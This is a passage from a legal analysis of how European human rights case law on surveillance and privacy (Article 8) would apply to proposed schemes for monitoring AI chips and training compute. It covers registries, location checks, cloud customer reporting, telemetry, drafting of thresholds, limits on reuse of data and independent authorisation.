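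It is harder to say whether a company's compute records engage Article 8. Centrum för rättvisa, a foundation, won its case, but its complaint was about correspondence, and *Green Alliance* shows why that matters. In that case, an environmental association challenged Bulgarian regulations that let the State Agency for National Security place "agents on cover" in private organisations, where they do an ordinary job under their real names and secretly report to the agency. A 2018 amendment removed the requirement that the organisation consent (Vassileva, *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, 2026). The Court unanimously found a violation of Article 8, although nobody had shown that an agent ever joined the association.

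The Court found that such an agent would affect two of the association's own rights. He could obtain its correspondence, a term that covers the communications of legal persons, including those already stored on a device. He would also have long-term access to its offices, which count as its "home". The Court then saw no need to decide whether the association's private life, "if any", was also affected.

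A company that objects to a chip registry therefore has to show that the registry affects its correspondence or its premises. An entry with a serial number and an owner's name affects neither. Physical inspections bring officials into the data centre, so both the random visits that Fist and Grunewald propose and the audits in Huizenga's bill could raise the question of whether Article 8's protection of the "home" applies.

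Telemetry that copies code or training data has a closer precedent. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), tax auditors demanded a copy of everything on a server shared by three companies, including employees' private emails. The Court accepted that this interfered with the companies' home and correspondence but found no violation, by five votes to two. It gave Norway somewhat more latitude because the measure concerned companies rather than an individual. A government could still argue that a model's weights are not correspondence. No known ruling addresses this argument, which is weaker for training data because it may contain real people's messages.

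### Where interference starts, and how it grows

In *Big Brother Watch*, the British government accepted that there had been an interference, but argued that the only meaningful one occurred when GCHQ selected communications for examination. A similar argument could be made that a registry entry harms nobody if no official ever opens it.

The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, relying on earlier rulings that merely storing data about someone's private life is an interference. It makes no difference if the data are in a code that only a few people with the right computer can read. This largely answers the objection that telemetry is just a stream of numbers, at least if the numbers relate to an identifiable person.

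The interference does grow more serious over the four stages of bulk interception, which have rough counterparts in compute monitoring:

| Stage of bulk interception | Nearest equivalent in compute monitoring |
|---|---|
| The agency collects traffic and keeps it for an initial period | A landmark server logs a chip's replies, or a cloud firm files a customer's details |
| It applies selectors, mostly by automated means | Software compares the records with a threshold, such as 10²⁵ operations, or with a list of names or countries |
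| Analysts examine what the selectors have picked out | An official opens the file of a flagged customer or developer |
| The agency keeps, uses and may share the results | The finding goes into a report, a licensing decision or another agency's files |

A compute threshold picks out a type of activity, much as a complex query does in interception. A director's name on a watch list works like a strong selector, because the software then searches for a particular person. The Court considers safeguards most important at the later stages. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, similarly found that the main interference occurs when agencies process or access stored personal data.

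Interception and chip registry searches both become more intrusive as they go on, but the analogy is limited because a registry search may end less intrusively. An analyst may end up reading somebody's private messages, while an official searching the registry may learn only that a firm in Rotterdam owns 4,000 processors.

The second premise also requires the state to be responsible. This is usually easy to show when a statute obliges a private firm to keep the records. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the German government conceded that it had interfered with private life by making telephone companies store their customers' details. No law, however, requires Nvidia's new contract terms for foreign neoclouds. A summary by the Registry of the European Court of Human Rights gives a comparable example. When a private employer monitors an employee's messages, the state has not interfered, but it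 still has a duty to protect the employee's privacy. A European customer who objected to Nvidia's software would have to argue that the state had failed in that duty, which is usually a harder case to make.

### What chip locations and usage totals reveal

The Court was not persuaded that intercepting data about messages in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than intercepting their content, although governments have often treated such data as less sensitive. Each message comes with several pieces of related communications data, so there is more of this data than content about each person. Enough of it can expose a person's contacts and movements even when the messages are encrypted or reveal little.

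The Court therefore tests the interception, retention and searching of related communications data against the same safeguards as content. Provided that those safeguards are in place, the rules on how the two kinds of data are treated need not be identical in every respect, because agencies use each kind differently.

The Court does not accept the argument "it is only metadata" from intelligence services, so it will not automatically accept it from a compute regulator. But its reasons were about what the data reveal, and much of the data collected through compute monitoring reveals far less than the metadata intelligence services collect.

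The location of a data-centre chip reveals less about a person than the location of a telephone, because the chip doesn't travel with anyone and may sit in the same rack for years. The checks are also too coarse to show where an engineer sleeps or whom she meets. The 600-kilometre limit in the Frankfurt example leaves a circle of about 1.1 million square kilometres, roughly three times the area of Germany. That would change if the duty extended to chips in laptops or home workstations and the checks became precise enough to find a building.

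The total number of operations in a training run is similarly uninformative about people. But that total is the sum of many smaller readings, which, if stored for each user account, could show when a particular researcher works, how often her jobs fail, and when she stopped. The Court found an interference on comparable facts in *Copland v. the United Kingdom* (2007). A college had collected and stored information about an employee's telephone, email and internet use without her knowledge, and her complaint did not depend on anyone having read her emails.

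The American proposal of 2024 for cloud customer reporting includes IP addresses and connection times, which are related communications data in the ordinary sense. Such records can show a person's approximate location and routine over months. Egan and Heim's list does not include them, so two schemes both called cloud customer reporting could differ considerably in how much they intrude.

American law draws the line elsewhere. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, separates objective usage figures from what customers store and process. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, probably does not protect figures such as the amount of computing power bought. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Lu thinks encrypted training data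 remain protected, because encrypting a file resembles locking a container, but acknowledges that the courts have not settled the point.

The Strasbourg court has no equivalent doctrine. In *Breyer*, it found that storing customers' details interfered with their Article 8 rights even though they had given those details to a telephone company. So the distinction that decides whether an American has any Fourth Amendment protection would affect only how much protection a European gets. The practical advice under both systems is nearly the same, which is to collect totals rather than content. Lu also warns that the figures that are easiest to measure may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

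### Open registration and hidden monitoring

An owner who fills in a registration form, unlike the target of a wiretap, knows that the state has a record of him, so much of the reason for the safeguards no longer applies. This is probably a government's best argument for treating a chip registry more leniently than an interception system.

Monitoring can be secret even when the law authorising it is published. The British code of practice on interception was a public document, approved by both Houses of Parliament, and one paragraph made clear that bulk interception was taking place. The Court accepted that the law was accessible but still treated the surveillance as secret, because people could not know whether GCHQ had examined their own messages. Similarly, a customer might know that cloud firms report some clients to the government without knowing that it is one of them.

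Bulgaria's agents were visible as colleagues, but the Court held that its surveillance principles apply even when the authorities conceal only the fact that a person in open contact with someone is gathering information for them. Its examples included service providers. A cloud firm is in a partly similar position if it openly checks a customer's passport and then reports the customer as high-risk without saying so. But the firm is obeying a general reporting duty, whereas the Bulgarian agent was an intelligence officer placed inside the organisation.

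Even an open registry could be used secretly, for example if intelligence officers searched it and would not say whom they had looked up. In April 2026, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 in *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria*, a case about a Bulgarian agency's refusal to disclose whether it had gathered information.

Collecting data from everybody does not by itself trigger the full list of safeguards. Every buyer of a prepaid SIM card in Germany had to register, and the applicants in *Breyer* complained of mass storage of data about innocent people, noting that the authorities' automated queries had risen from 26.62 million data sets in 2008 to 34.83 million in 2015. The Court nevertheless applied a fairly lenient test. It was stricter in *Ekimdzhiev* and *Škoberne*, which concerned retained communications data. The retention duties in those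 cases were also set out in published law and covered everyone, and the main difference from *Breyer* was how much the data revealed.

The third premise therefore needs rewording. The full safeguards should apply when people cannot tell whether the authorities are using records about them and those records reveal a good deal about their lives or communications. Many forms of compute monitoring meet only one of these conditions, and a registry of companies' chips may meet neither.

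### A lighter test: SIM cards and GPS

*Breyer* is the closest precedent for a duty to register. Patrick and Jonas Breyer, two German civil-liberties activists, objected to having to give their details when they activated prepaid SIM cards. The provision they challenged required the telephone company to store the customer's number, name, address, date of birth and contract date, but not whom the customer called, where the phone was or what anyone said. The Court therefore examined the complaint as one about personal data and private life, not correspondence.

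In *Requirement to collect data to identify users of pre-paid SIM cards*, the European Court of Human Rights (2020) announced that it had found no violation, by six votes to one, and described the interference as limited. Fifteen of the 34 member states surveyed required companies to store users' details, so there was no common European position to hold Germany to. The applicants argued that criminals could give false names or use foreign SIM cards, but the Court did not regard this as a reason to doubt the usefulness of registration as a whole. A government would no doubt cite that passage in response to critics who said that smugglers will not register their chips.

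The Court still considered safeguards under the lighter test. It looked at how long the companies kept the data, which authorities could request them, what legal basis each authority needed, and whether independent data protection bodies supervised the system. It did not require independent approval before each request.

The parallel with chips is close but incomplete. De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021), in *Adding and removing elements of the proportionality and necessity test*, note that from 2007 the German duty also covered data such as device numbers, which resemble a chip's identifier. The Court did not mention such data when it set out what was stored at the start of its assessment, so the judgment supports recording hardware only indirectly. De Hert and Bouchagiar also criticise the reasoning because, as their title indicates, they think the Court adjusted its test to reach the outcome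 it wanted. If they are right, a government should be careful about how much it relies on this one case.

The nearest case for location checks is *Uzun v. Germany* (2010). The police suspected Bernhard Uzun of taking part in bomb attacks by a left-wing extremist group. In December 1995 they built a GPS receiver into an accomplice's car. The receiver gave the car's position once a minute, and the police followed the two men's journeys for about three months. The Court found an interference because the police had systematically collected data on Uzun's movements and used them to build a picture of where he went.

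But the Court declined to apply its strict rules on telephone tapping as such. It reasoned that following a car on public roads reveals less about a person's conduct, opinions and feelings than listening to their conversations. It asked instead whether German law gave adequate protection against arbitrary use, and found that it did. The law allowed such tracking only for serious offences and when other methods were less promising, and the trial court could review it afterwards and exclude the evidence. The Court also took account of the seriousness of the bombings and the limited period of tracking, and found no violation.

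*Uzun* supports governments on the level of intrusion, since tracking a chip in a rack reveals much less than tracking a car. It supports them less on the reasons for monitoring, because the German police were investigating two suspects over a series of bombings, while a location scheme would check every covered chip whether or not anyone suspected its operator.

### The full list of safeguards

At the next level, the Court would test the law heading by heading. *Green Alliance* makes it easier to argue for applying this test outside interception, because the agents in that case tapped no calls and used no recording equipment. The Court compared the regulations governing the agents with the Bulgarian wiretapping law it had examined in *Ekimdzhiev*. According to Vassileva, the Court found that the agency could in theory target any organisation for an unlimited time after a purely internal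 decision, and that the regulations did not cover the handling of the resulting data at all.

Vassileva reasonably wonders whether these defects would have been as visible if the Court had not already studied Bulgaria's wiretapping law. The Court might be more sympathetic to a country whose surveillance laws have a better record. It said that it may need to adjust specific requirements to the type of intrusion, so a telemetry law would probably be assessed under the same headings as an interception law, but not against identical rules.

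### Measures that safeguards might not save

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), better procedures would not have been enough to satisfy Article 8. Russian law required messaging services to store the contents of all users' messages for up to six months and data about those messages for a year, and to give the security services whatever they needed to decrypt the messages. In 2017 the Federal Security Service ordered Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of several terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it could not do this for its end-to-end encrypted chats without a backdoor that would weaken the encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the order.

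The Court unanimously found a violation. It criticised the blanket storage and the security services' direct access to the data, problems that tighter rules could in principle have fixed. It objected more fundamentally to the decryption duty, which it held to be disproportionate. To read the messages of a few suspects, the messaging service would have had to make everybody's messages less secure, including those of people who posed no threat, and criminals could have exploited the same weakness.

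Cloud computing presents a similar problem. As Lu explains, Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys, and offer "confidential computing", which processes data inside isolated hardware that the cloud firm cannot see into. A duty to report what those customers are training could force the firms to build a way around these protections. Lu concludes that American courts would probably strike down a broad duty of this kind because writing the code would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. That right would belong to the cloud firm, whereas in Strasbourg the right belonged to the user, so a customer could bring the case even if the firm was willing to cooperate.

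### The standard for each scheme

All the results below are predictions by analogy, and the last column is a judgement about how well the precedents fit.

| Scheme | Most likely result | What could change it | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | Lighter test, as in *Breyer* | A registry that lists only companies may fall outside Article 8; undisclosed searches by intelligence agencies would call for more safeguards | Fairly sure |
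| **Location checks** | Lighter test, as in *Uzun* | Precise tracking of portable or home devices would be more intrusive | Fairly sure |
| **Cloud customer reporting** | Lighter test for identity checks and narrow reports | Connection records, or broad reporting that customers cannot discover, would point to the full list | Only moderately sure |
| **Workload telemetry** | Full list, where the data include users' activity or content | Bare totals would need less; a duty to break encryption for all customers could be disproportionate in itself | Moderately sure for content, unsure for machine readings |

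None of the 34 states surveyed in *Breyer* allowed its authorities to keep their own database of telephone subscribers. In Germany the companies held the data and the authorities had to request them. A central chip registry in a ministry would remove the need for such requests, and the Court might then expect tighter rules on who can search it. The concern is probably weaker for a list of companies and serial numbers than for a list of people, which is a good reason to keep individuals' names out of the registry where a company's name will do.

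Location checks on fixed chips may reveal too little about individuals to engage Article 8. If they do engage it, they are much less intrusive than the three months of minute-by-minute tracking that the Court accepted in *Uzun*. On-site audits need separate treatment, because a company can complain about entry to its premises even if no personal data are involved.

The choice of standard is hardest for cloud customer reporting. *Michaud v. France* (2012) supports the lighter test. French lawyers had to report clients whom they suspected of money laundering, and the Court found no violation after an ordinary proportionality review. It relied on the duty covering only certain activities and on lawyers reporting first to the head of their own bar, who acted as a filter. Egan and Heim's scheme is also narrow, applying only to very large customers, but it has no comparable filter between the cloud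 firm and the government.

The 2024 American proposal would be harder to defend on these terms. Its duty to report models useful for malicious cyber activity applied to what a cloud firm already knew, but Lu observes that the proposal did not explain how to determine a model's capabilities. To comply, a firm might feel it had to look at its customers' data, which would extend the scheme from names and totals to content.

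For workload telemetry, the Article 8 analysis depends mainly on what information leaves the machine. The secure processor that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe would send out little more than a yes or no. Under the reasoning in *Big Brother Watch*, the automated check could still be an interference, but a slight one if the processor immediately discarded all other data. Continuous readings of power use and memory traffic are an intermediate category. No decided case is very close to them, and much would depend on whether an analyst could connect them to a person.

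Copying code, data or weights is more serious, and the Court would probably apply the full list of safeguards if the people concerned did not know about it. An open demand to one developer would be closer to the Norwegian tax audit, and the Court might again accept ordinary safeguards. *Podchasov* would be relevant only if the law made cloud firms weaken protection for customers in general. Even then the comparison is uncertain, because the case concerned private conversations and many cloud customers are companies running commercial jobs. The argument would be strongest for a hospital or a messaging service that used the same encrypted cloud.

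A state might also run several schemes at once. In *Uzun* the Court took account of the other surveillance that different authorities were conducting at the same time, including visual observation. A registry entry, a passport number and a log of working hours each reveal fairly little. If officials could search all three by a person's name, they would come closer to the detailed picture that concerned the Court in *Big Brother Watch*, and the case for the full list would be much stronger.

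## Defined scope: the grounds for monitoring and who may be monitored

The first two of the eight criteria concern the grounds for monitoring and who may be monitored. A scheme subject only to the lighter test would still have to define both, because its law must also be foreseeable.

The law has to show the limits of officials' discretion, but its definitions of the grounds for monitoring and of who may be monitored need not be exhaustive. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, the Court said that a state need not name every offence that could lead to interception. Nor must it describe in advance all the conduct that might prompt surveillance on national security grounds, since threats to national security vary and can be unexpected.

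### Lists of dangers in Germany and Sweden

The G 10 Act, the German statute behind strategic monitoring, at first allowed it for a single purpose, which was to detect an armed attack on the country. In practice this meant watching the Warsaw Pact. An amendment in 1994 extended the list to six dangers:

- an armed attack on Germany;
- international terrorist attacks in Germany;
- international arms trafficking, and prohibited foreign trade in goods, software and technology "in cases of considerable importance";
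- the smuggling of substantial quantities of drugs into Germany;
- the counterfeiting of money abroad;
- money laundering connected with any of the previous three.

In *Weber and Saravia*, the applicants objected that no current danger was comparable to the Cold War threat of attack by a nuclear power, and that drugs, counterfeiting and money laundering did not endanger public safety enough to justify such intrusive monitoring. The Court agreed that the range of subjects was very broad but accepted it because the statute set out the serious offences in detail and attached strict conditions to each monitoring order. Germany's constitutional court had also ruled that counterfeiting could justify monitoring only if it threatened the country's monetary stability.

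The third danger comes closest to the purpose of tracking AI chips. The German government told the European Court of Human Rights that strategic monitoring had prevented exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to countries under embargo, and had improved export control generally. The Court did not examine this claim separately, so its decision is better evidence that export control is an acceptable ground for surveillance than that surveillance helps to enforce export controls. German intelligence searched foreign communications for signs of illegal trade, whereas a chip registry would list everyone who lawfully owned the chips.

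Sweden's law may be the better precedent on this point. It allowed signals intelligence for eight purposes. The fourth covered the spread of weapons of mass destruction, military equipment and "other similar specified products". The official papers accompanying the bill explained that this included activities relevant to Sweden's commitments on non-proliferation and export control, even if they were not crimes and broke no international convention. In *Centrum för rättvisa*, the Court read the statute together with those papers and found the grounds clear enough, given that the system was meant to detect unknown foreign threats that could change over time.

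That helps a government that wants records of both lawful and illegal chip sales. The government would still have to specify AI chips and argue that they are similar to military equipment, so it would do better to write a separate ground for them.

The export-control grounds would not help a government much if it were more worried about what an AI model can do than about where the chips go. Sweden's fifth purpose includes serious IT threats to services such as energy, water and banking, but only threats from abroad, so it would not cover a domestic company training a model with dangerous abilities. A law aimed at such models would need to name those abilities as a ground for monitoring.

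### Vague grounds in Russia and wide grounds in Britain

Russian law allowed interception after the authorities received information about "events or activities" endangering national, military, economic or ecological security. No Russian law defined these events or activities. The Court found that this gave officials almost unlimited discretion to decide what counted as a threat and whether it was serious enough to justify interception.

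The criminal grounds were clearer but very wide, covering any offence with a maximum sentence of more than three years, including pickpocketing. The Court accepted that people could tell which offences were covered, but noted the breadth with concern.

The law was also loose about who could be monitored. The authorities could intercept the calls of suspects and of anyone who "may have information" about an offence. Intercepting the calls of someone who is not a suspect can be justified, but neither the legislation nor settled case law explained how to apply this phrase. Judges could in principle have set limits case by case, but Russian courts sometimes approved the interception of all telephone calls in an area where a crime had occurred, without naming a person or phone number.

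The British grounds were broad too. A minister could issue a bulk warrant to protect national security, to prevent or detect serious crime, or to safeguard the country's economic well-being where that was also relevant to national security. But the statute defined serious crime, and the commissioner who supervised interception had explained what "national security" meant in practice. In *Big Brother Watch*, the Court reasoned that wide grounds increase the potential for abuse, but that narrow grounds protect people only if other safeguards keep the authorities within them. Wide grounds can therefore be acceptable if the rest of the system compensates for them.

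On the second criterion, the British warrants named nobody and set no limit on how many messages could be intercepted. While a warrant was in force, GCHQ apparently intercepted everything on the chosen cable routes. The main limit was that GCHQ had to use its knowledge of internet traffic, and regular surveys, to choose the routes most likely to carry communications that were described in the minister's certificate and had a sender or recipient outside the British Islands.

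The Court accepted this as sufficiently foreseeable. It had difficulty imagining how a bulk system could define the circumstances more narrowly. People cannot control the route their messages take, so tighter rules on the choice of cables would not have helped them predict interception.

This reasoning does not apply well to AI chips. A data centre operator knows which chips it has bought and where they are, and a developer knows roughly how large a training run it is planning. Lawmakers can therefore define who is covered using facts that those people can check, so the Court could reasonably expect more precision from a compute monitoring law than it did from the British law.

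The Court was also stricter about what analysts could read after collection. The minister's certificate was supposed to limit this, but the Court found its phrases, such as "material providing intelligence on terrorism", too general to restrict anything. A chip registry could have the same defect if the law defined precisely which chips to list but let officials open any entry "relevant to national security".

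### Who falls within the four schemes

**Chip registry.** Huizenga's text is fairly strong on the first criterion, because stopping the diversion of controlled chips resembles the German and Swedish grounds. A registry meant only to show who has computing power would be harder to defend, since the law would not identify the danger that makes this knowledge necessary. Huizenga's text has a long list of people who may have to supply information, but a company knows whether it designs, sells or guards chips, so the list is much clearer than the Russian phrase about people who may have information. The record would also name end-users, some of whom may not design, sell or guard chips, so a European version should mention them expressly.

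The ground for location checks is also narrow, because they are meant to confirm that a chip is where it is supposed to be. Operators can tell that Huizenga's text applies to them, but not which kind of check they will face. A European law could base the choice of check on published criteria, for example by requiring electronic checks only in countries where investigators have documented smuggling.

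**Cloud customer reporting.** Under Egan and Heim's scheme, customers can work out whether they use enough computing power to need an identity check, but they cannot easily tell whether their funding is "unclear" or their links to a country of concern are "strong", either of which might lead to a report to the government. The parent-company test in the American rule of November 2026 is more definite. The government could make Egan and Heim's example of a director with a foreign research post equally definite by publishing a list of the institutions concerned.

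The ground for monitoring matters most in workload telemetry, because the same readings could serve many purposes. In a design like that of Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, the law, or a public document made under it, should set out the rules that the secure processor enforces. Otherwise the law has not really defined the scope of the monitoring.

Telemetry can also cover more people than its threshold suggests. Software that must find every training run above 10²⁵ operations must also count the operations in smaller runs. The Court accepted similar incidental collection of domestic messages in the British case, but a telemetry law should still bar officials from examining the smaller runs. It should also prohibit orders for detailed readings from an entire data centre when only one customer is under suspicion, because such orders would closely resemble the Russian ones that covered whole areas.

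### Three ways to draft a trigger

A company cannot comply with a duty to register its chips or report its customers unless it knows that the duty applies. Whether it can know this depends largely on the trigger, the fact that brings a company or a training run within the law.

Suppose a law covers every chip that scores at least 5,000 on the American scale of total processing performance. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the law would cover it, and a buyer could check this from the data sheet before ordering. Officials would not have to make a judgement about the buyer.

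Under a per-chip threshold, a university with one H100 would have to register it, while a company with 10,000 chips scoring 4,900 each would not have to register any. The company's chips would have a combined score of 49 million, about four times the limit for restricted customers in the November rule. A second trigger based on the owner's total capacity would close this gap.

One ground for monitoring is a **training run above a stated number of operations**. A developer can estimate the total in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. The earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for 30 days came to about 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent of peak speed. At 35 per cent the total would be 9.0 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold, and at 45 per cent it would be 1.15 × 10²⁵, just over it.

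A developer close to the compute threshold may not know whether its training run will exceed it until the run is under way. The EU's AI Act sensibly allows for this, because its notification period can start during the run.

Cloud firms have a harder task because they know how many chip-hours they have sold but not necessarily how efficiently the customer used them. A firm that assumed full speed in the same example would calculate about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations and report a run that might be well below the threshold. The law should prescribe a counting method and specify whether abandoned runs and later fine-tuning count.

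The reporting duty in the 2024 US proposal covered large models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Lu explains that a model had to meet the technical conditions for a "dual-use foundation model" or other technical parameters of concern, and also have capabilities that could "aid or automate aspects of" malicious cyber activity.

The first part was partly measurable, since a dual-use foundation model had to be a general-purpose model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns). The second part excluded very little, because the examples of malicious activity included social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information), and almost any competent language model can write a deceptive email.

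The cloud firm would also be reporting on a model that might not be finished, so it would have to predict what the model could do. Two firms with the same facts could reasonably reach opposite conclusions. According to Lu, the proposal let the Secretary of Commerce decide how to judge whether a model was potentially capable of malicious use.

There is good reason to want a trigger of this kind, because danger depends on what a model can do, and a small model may be more dangerous than a large one. The Court also accepts that some threats are difficult to define beforehand. The government could reduce the drafting problem by publishing technical criteria before the duty begins. In the British case the Court took account of a public code of practice as well as the statute, so the details need not all be in primary legislation. Without such criteria, the trigger would share some of the weakness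 of Russia's undefined "events or activities".

| Trigger | Can a company tell that it is covered? | Who decides? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip performance** | Yes, before buying | The published figure | Ignores how many chips the owner has and what they do |
| **Training operations** | Usually, before or during the run | The published figure, if the counting method is fixed | Cloud firms may have to estimate; developers can split a run between providers |
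| **Potential capabilities** | Often not | Largely an official, unless published criteria settle the matter | Similar models may receive different treatment |

By analogy with the four rulings, the first two triggers would very probably be foreseeable enough, but the third, as proposed in 2024, would be doubtful.

### When a threshold becomes outdated

One objection to a numerical threshold is that AI changes faster than legislation. As chips improve, more companies can afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations, including many with no dangerous plans, so the threshold can become too low. It can become too high at the same time, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing required halved every year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years, and a threshold of 10²⁵ would miss it.

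Companies also design products to avoid fixed numerical limits. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, Nvidia made the A800, a version of its A100 chip whose connection to other chips was slow enough to fall outside the restrictions.

The compute threshold can change as long as the new one is public before it takes effect. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act, a published measure that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Judgements about capabilities fit better in this designation process than in a cloud firm's reporting duty, because the developer learns of the decision and can contest it.

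The reply is convincing on foreseeability, although updates to the threshold will always lag somewhat behind the technology. But an official who can lower the threshold freely can extend the monitoring to almost anyone. The statute should therefore state the reasons that justify a change, and perhaps set a minimum below which only the legislature can lower the threshold.

A secret threshold would be hard to reconcile with the Court's view that even technical rules must be public if they affect people's privacy, though a government might prefer one so that smugglers and developers could not stay just below it. The government could more plausibly keep secret the warning signs that analysts look for in records they already hold, which are closer to the search terms in an interception system.

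### Reuse for other purposes

Records collected to catch smugglers could be useful to many other officials. A tax office could use a chip registry to see what expensive equipment a company owns. An immigration service could use the nationalities, home addresses and identity document numbers on Egan and Heim's list. The 2024 American proposal would have collected the start and end dates of certain training runs, from which a state-backed competitor might learn when to expect a rival's next model.

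The Court does not prohibit the reuse of intercepted data. In *Ships Waste Oil Collector B.V. and Others v. the Netherlands*, Dutch authorities had lawfully tapped telephones in criminal investigations and passed some of the data to the Competition Authority, which used them against companies in a price-fixing investigation. The Grand Chamber held that passing on the data for further use was an interference separate from the original tapping and needed its own safeguards. It nevertheless found no violation, as the Court announced in *Judgment concerning the Netherlands* (2025).

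Ward (2025), in *Ships Waste Oil Collector B.V. and Others v Netherlands*, a commentary on the case, notes that most of the many dissenting opinions dealt with the safeguards for sharing data between agencies. A government should not assume that permission to collect compute records covers every later use, but a new use with its own clear legal basis might well be lawful.

The German and Swedish laws contained stricter limits. Germany's constitutional court required the intelligence service to mark personal data from strategic monitoring and to use them only for the dangers listed in the statute. The Strasbourg court counted this in Germany's favour. The data could also help to prevent or prosecute certain offences, if there were factual grounds for suspecting someone or that person was already under individual monitoring. But those offences ranged from high treason to subsidy fraud and,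 in the decision's English text, "infiltration of foreigners". A closed list can therefore still allow records to be used for economic or immigration enforcement if it is long enough.

Swedish signals intelligence could not be used in criminal proceedings, and the agency issued its reports on the condition that they not be used in criminal investigations. This helped persuade the Court to accept that certain police departments could commission intelligence. The agency also intercepted some signals purely to study changes in technology, and could use them as intelligence only if that use fit one of the eight purposes. A telemetry law could treat the readings that engineers collect to find faulty chips in the same way.

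For a chip registry or location checks, a clause along these lines would prevent most reuse:

> An authority may use records held under this Act only to detect or prevent the unlawful export or diversion of the chips listed in the Schedule. It may not use them to assess tax, to make an immigration decision or to give any business a commercial advantage. Only the legislature may add a purpose.

The first sentence limits monitoring mainly through the word "only", and adding a phrase such as "and related purposes" would undo that limit. The second sentence stops an official from arguing that a suspected smuggler's tax return is part of the smuggling investigation. British law similarly allowed interception for the country's economic well-being only where national security was also involved, which made it harder to justify spying for ordinary commercial gain.

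A clause this strict would require officials to ignore any evidence they found of a serious but unrelated crime. Lawmakers who found that unacceptable could name a few grave offences and require factual grounds for suspicion, as Germany did. After the Dutch judgment, the Court would probably accept that version too.

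## Independent authorisation and supervision

A law can restrict the use of compute records to catching smugglers, but the restriction has little effect if only the agency using the records checks how they are used. The third criterion therefore concerns who approves monitoring before it starts, the seventh concerns who supervises it, and part of the fourth concerns approval for searches of the collected data.

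These rules would apply in full only to compute schemes that need the full list of safeguards. A scheme under the lighter test, as in *Breyer*, could probably satisfy that test with less independent authorisation and supervision.

### Approval before monitoring starts

In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights held that a body independent of the executive must authorise bulk interception at the outset. The Court called judicial approval an "important safeguard against arbitrariness" but not a "necessary requirement".

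The agency must tell this body the purpose of the interception and which cables or other routes it is likely to tap. Otherwise the body could not judge whether the operation was necessary or whether those routes suited the purpose. For workload telemetry, the equivalent of the routes would be the data centres, types of chip and readings the agency wants. An application for "data relevant to AI safety" from "cloud providers" would give the body almost nothing to assess.

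The British system failed because a government minister issued the warrants. More than one official inside the agency had to review each application first, and the application had to explain why the interception was necessary and whether less intrusive means would do. The Court thought this internal review valuable, but neither the officials nor the minister was independent of the executive.

British warrants did not name individual cables because the government considered that impractical. They described the "sorts of bearers" (channels within the cables) that GCHQ would tap, and the Court did not list this among the system's failings. A telemetry authorisation might likewise be able to describe a class of data centres without naming each one.

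The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has since replaced the law the Court examined, as ITPro's *GCHQ's mass surveillance regime ruled unlawful* notes. Under the Act, a judicial commissioner must normally approve the minister's decision before a warrant takes effect.

The Court has not always objected to ministers authorising surveillance. In *Kennedy*, it found no violation in a British system under which ministers signed warrants for targeted interception. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Mass surveillance* shows that the Court gave weight to the commissioner who supervised the system and the tribunal that heard complaints. Strong later checks can apparently make up for the lack of independent approval when the surveillance is narrow. By analogy, a minister might be allowed to order location checks on one suspected smuggler, but not continuous telemetry from every data centre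 in the country.

Sweden did better because its permits came from a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Court. The government appointed that court's members, but they served fixed four-year terms, experienced judges presided, and neither ministers nor parliament could interfere with its binding decisions. In *Centrum för rättvisa*, the European Court of Human Rights had no doubt that the Foreign Intelligence Court was independent.

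When applying for a permit, the Swedish signals agency had to specify the intelligence it needed, the cables, the search terms or categories of search terms, and the length of the permit. The Foreign Intelligence Court could grant a permit only if no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose and the expected information was clearly worth more than the loss of privacy. It could not grant a permit that concerned only one individual. Some of the court's members had to have special expertise relevant to its work. A body that approves telemetry would need similar expertise, because a judge alone might not know whether an agency needs memory readings or could manage with a monthly total.

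The Swedish court had never held a public hearing, and all its decisions were confidential. The Strasbourg judges accepted this because of the need for secrecy and because a privacy representative could read the whole file and speak at the hearings. A compute monitoring scheme would have less reason for secrecy, since the operators usually know about the monitoring. The approving body could probably publish its decisions with company names and technical details removed.

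### When a judge's approval means little

Russia required a judge's approval for most interception, but its authorisation procedure also failed. The applicant in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* submitted notes by several district courts, according to which interception requests often came without supporting material and the judges never asked for any. A request only had to mention that information existed about a crime or a threat to security. The judges refused requests only for reasons such as a missing signature, no reference to an offence, or an offence for which the law did not allow interception.

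Poland raises a similar concern. EDRi's *European Court of Human Rights*, an article on a Polish surveillance case, reports that Polish courts approve up to 99 per cent of wiretapping requests, and argues that the procedure encourages judges to agree. A high approval rate does not prove that judges are careless, because the police may submit only strong requests. A high rate is more worrying if the judges see no evidence, as in Russia.

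Urgent cases need an exception, and the Court accepts one if a judge can properly review it afterwards. The Swedish agency could issue itself a permit when waiting would cause serious problems, but it had to inform the Foreign Intelligence Court immediately. If that court revoked the permit, the agency had to destroy everything collected under it.

The Russian authorities could intercept calls for 48 hours without a judge's approval. The judge could then refuse to let the interception continue, but could not rule on whether the case had been urgent or whether the authorities should destroy the recordings. In national security cases, the law did not require an immediate serious danger. In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights objected that surveillance under Poland's Anti-Terrorism Act could run for three months before anyone independent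 of the service conducting it reviewed it.

An emergency rule for compute monitoring would make sense if smugglers were about to move a shipment of chips. It would be harder to justify for a month-long training run, because an independent body could normally decide within a day or two.

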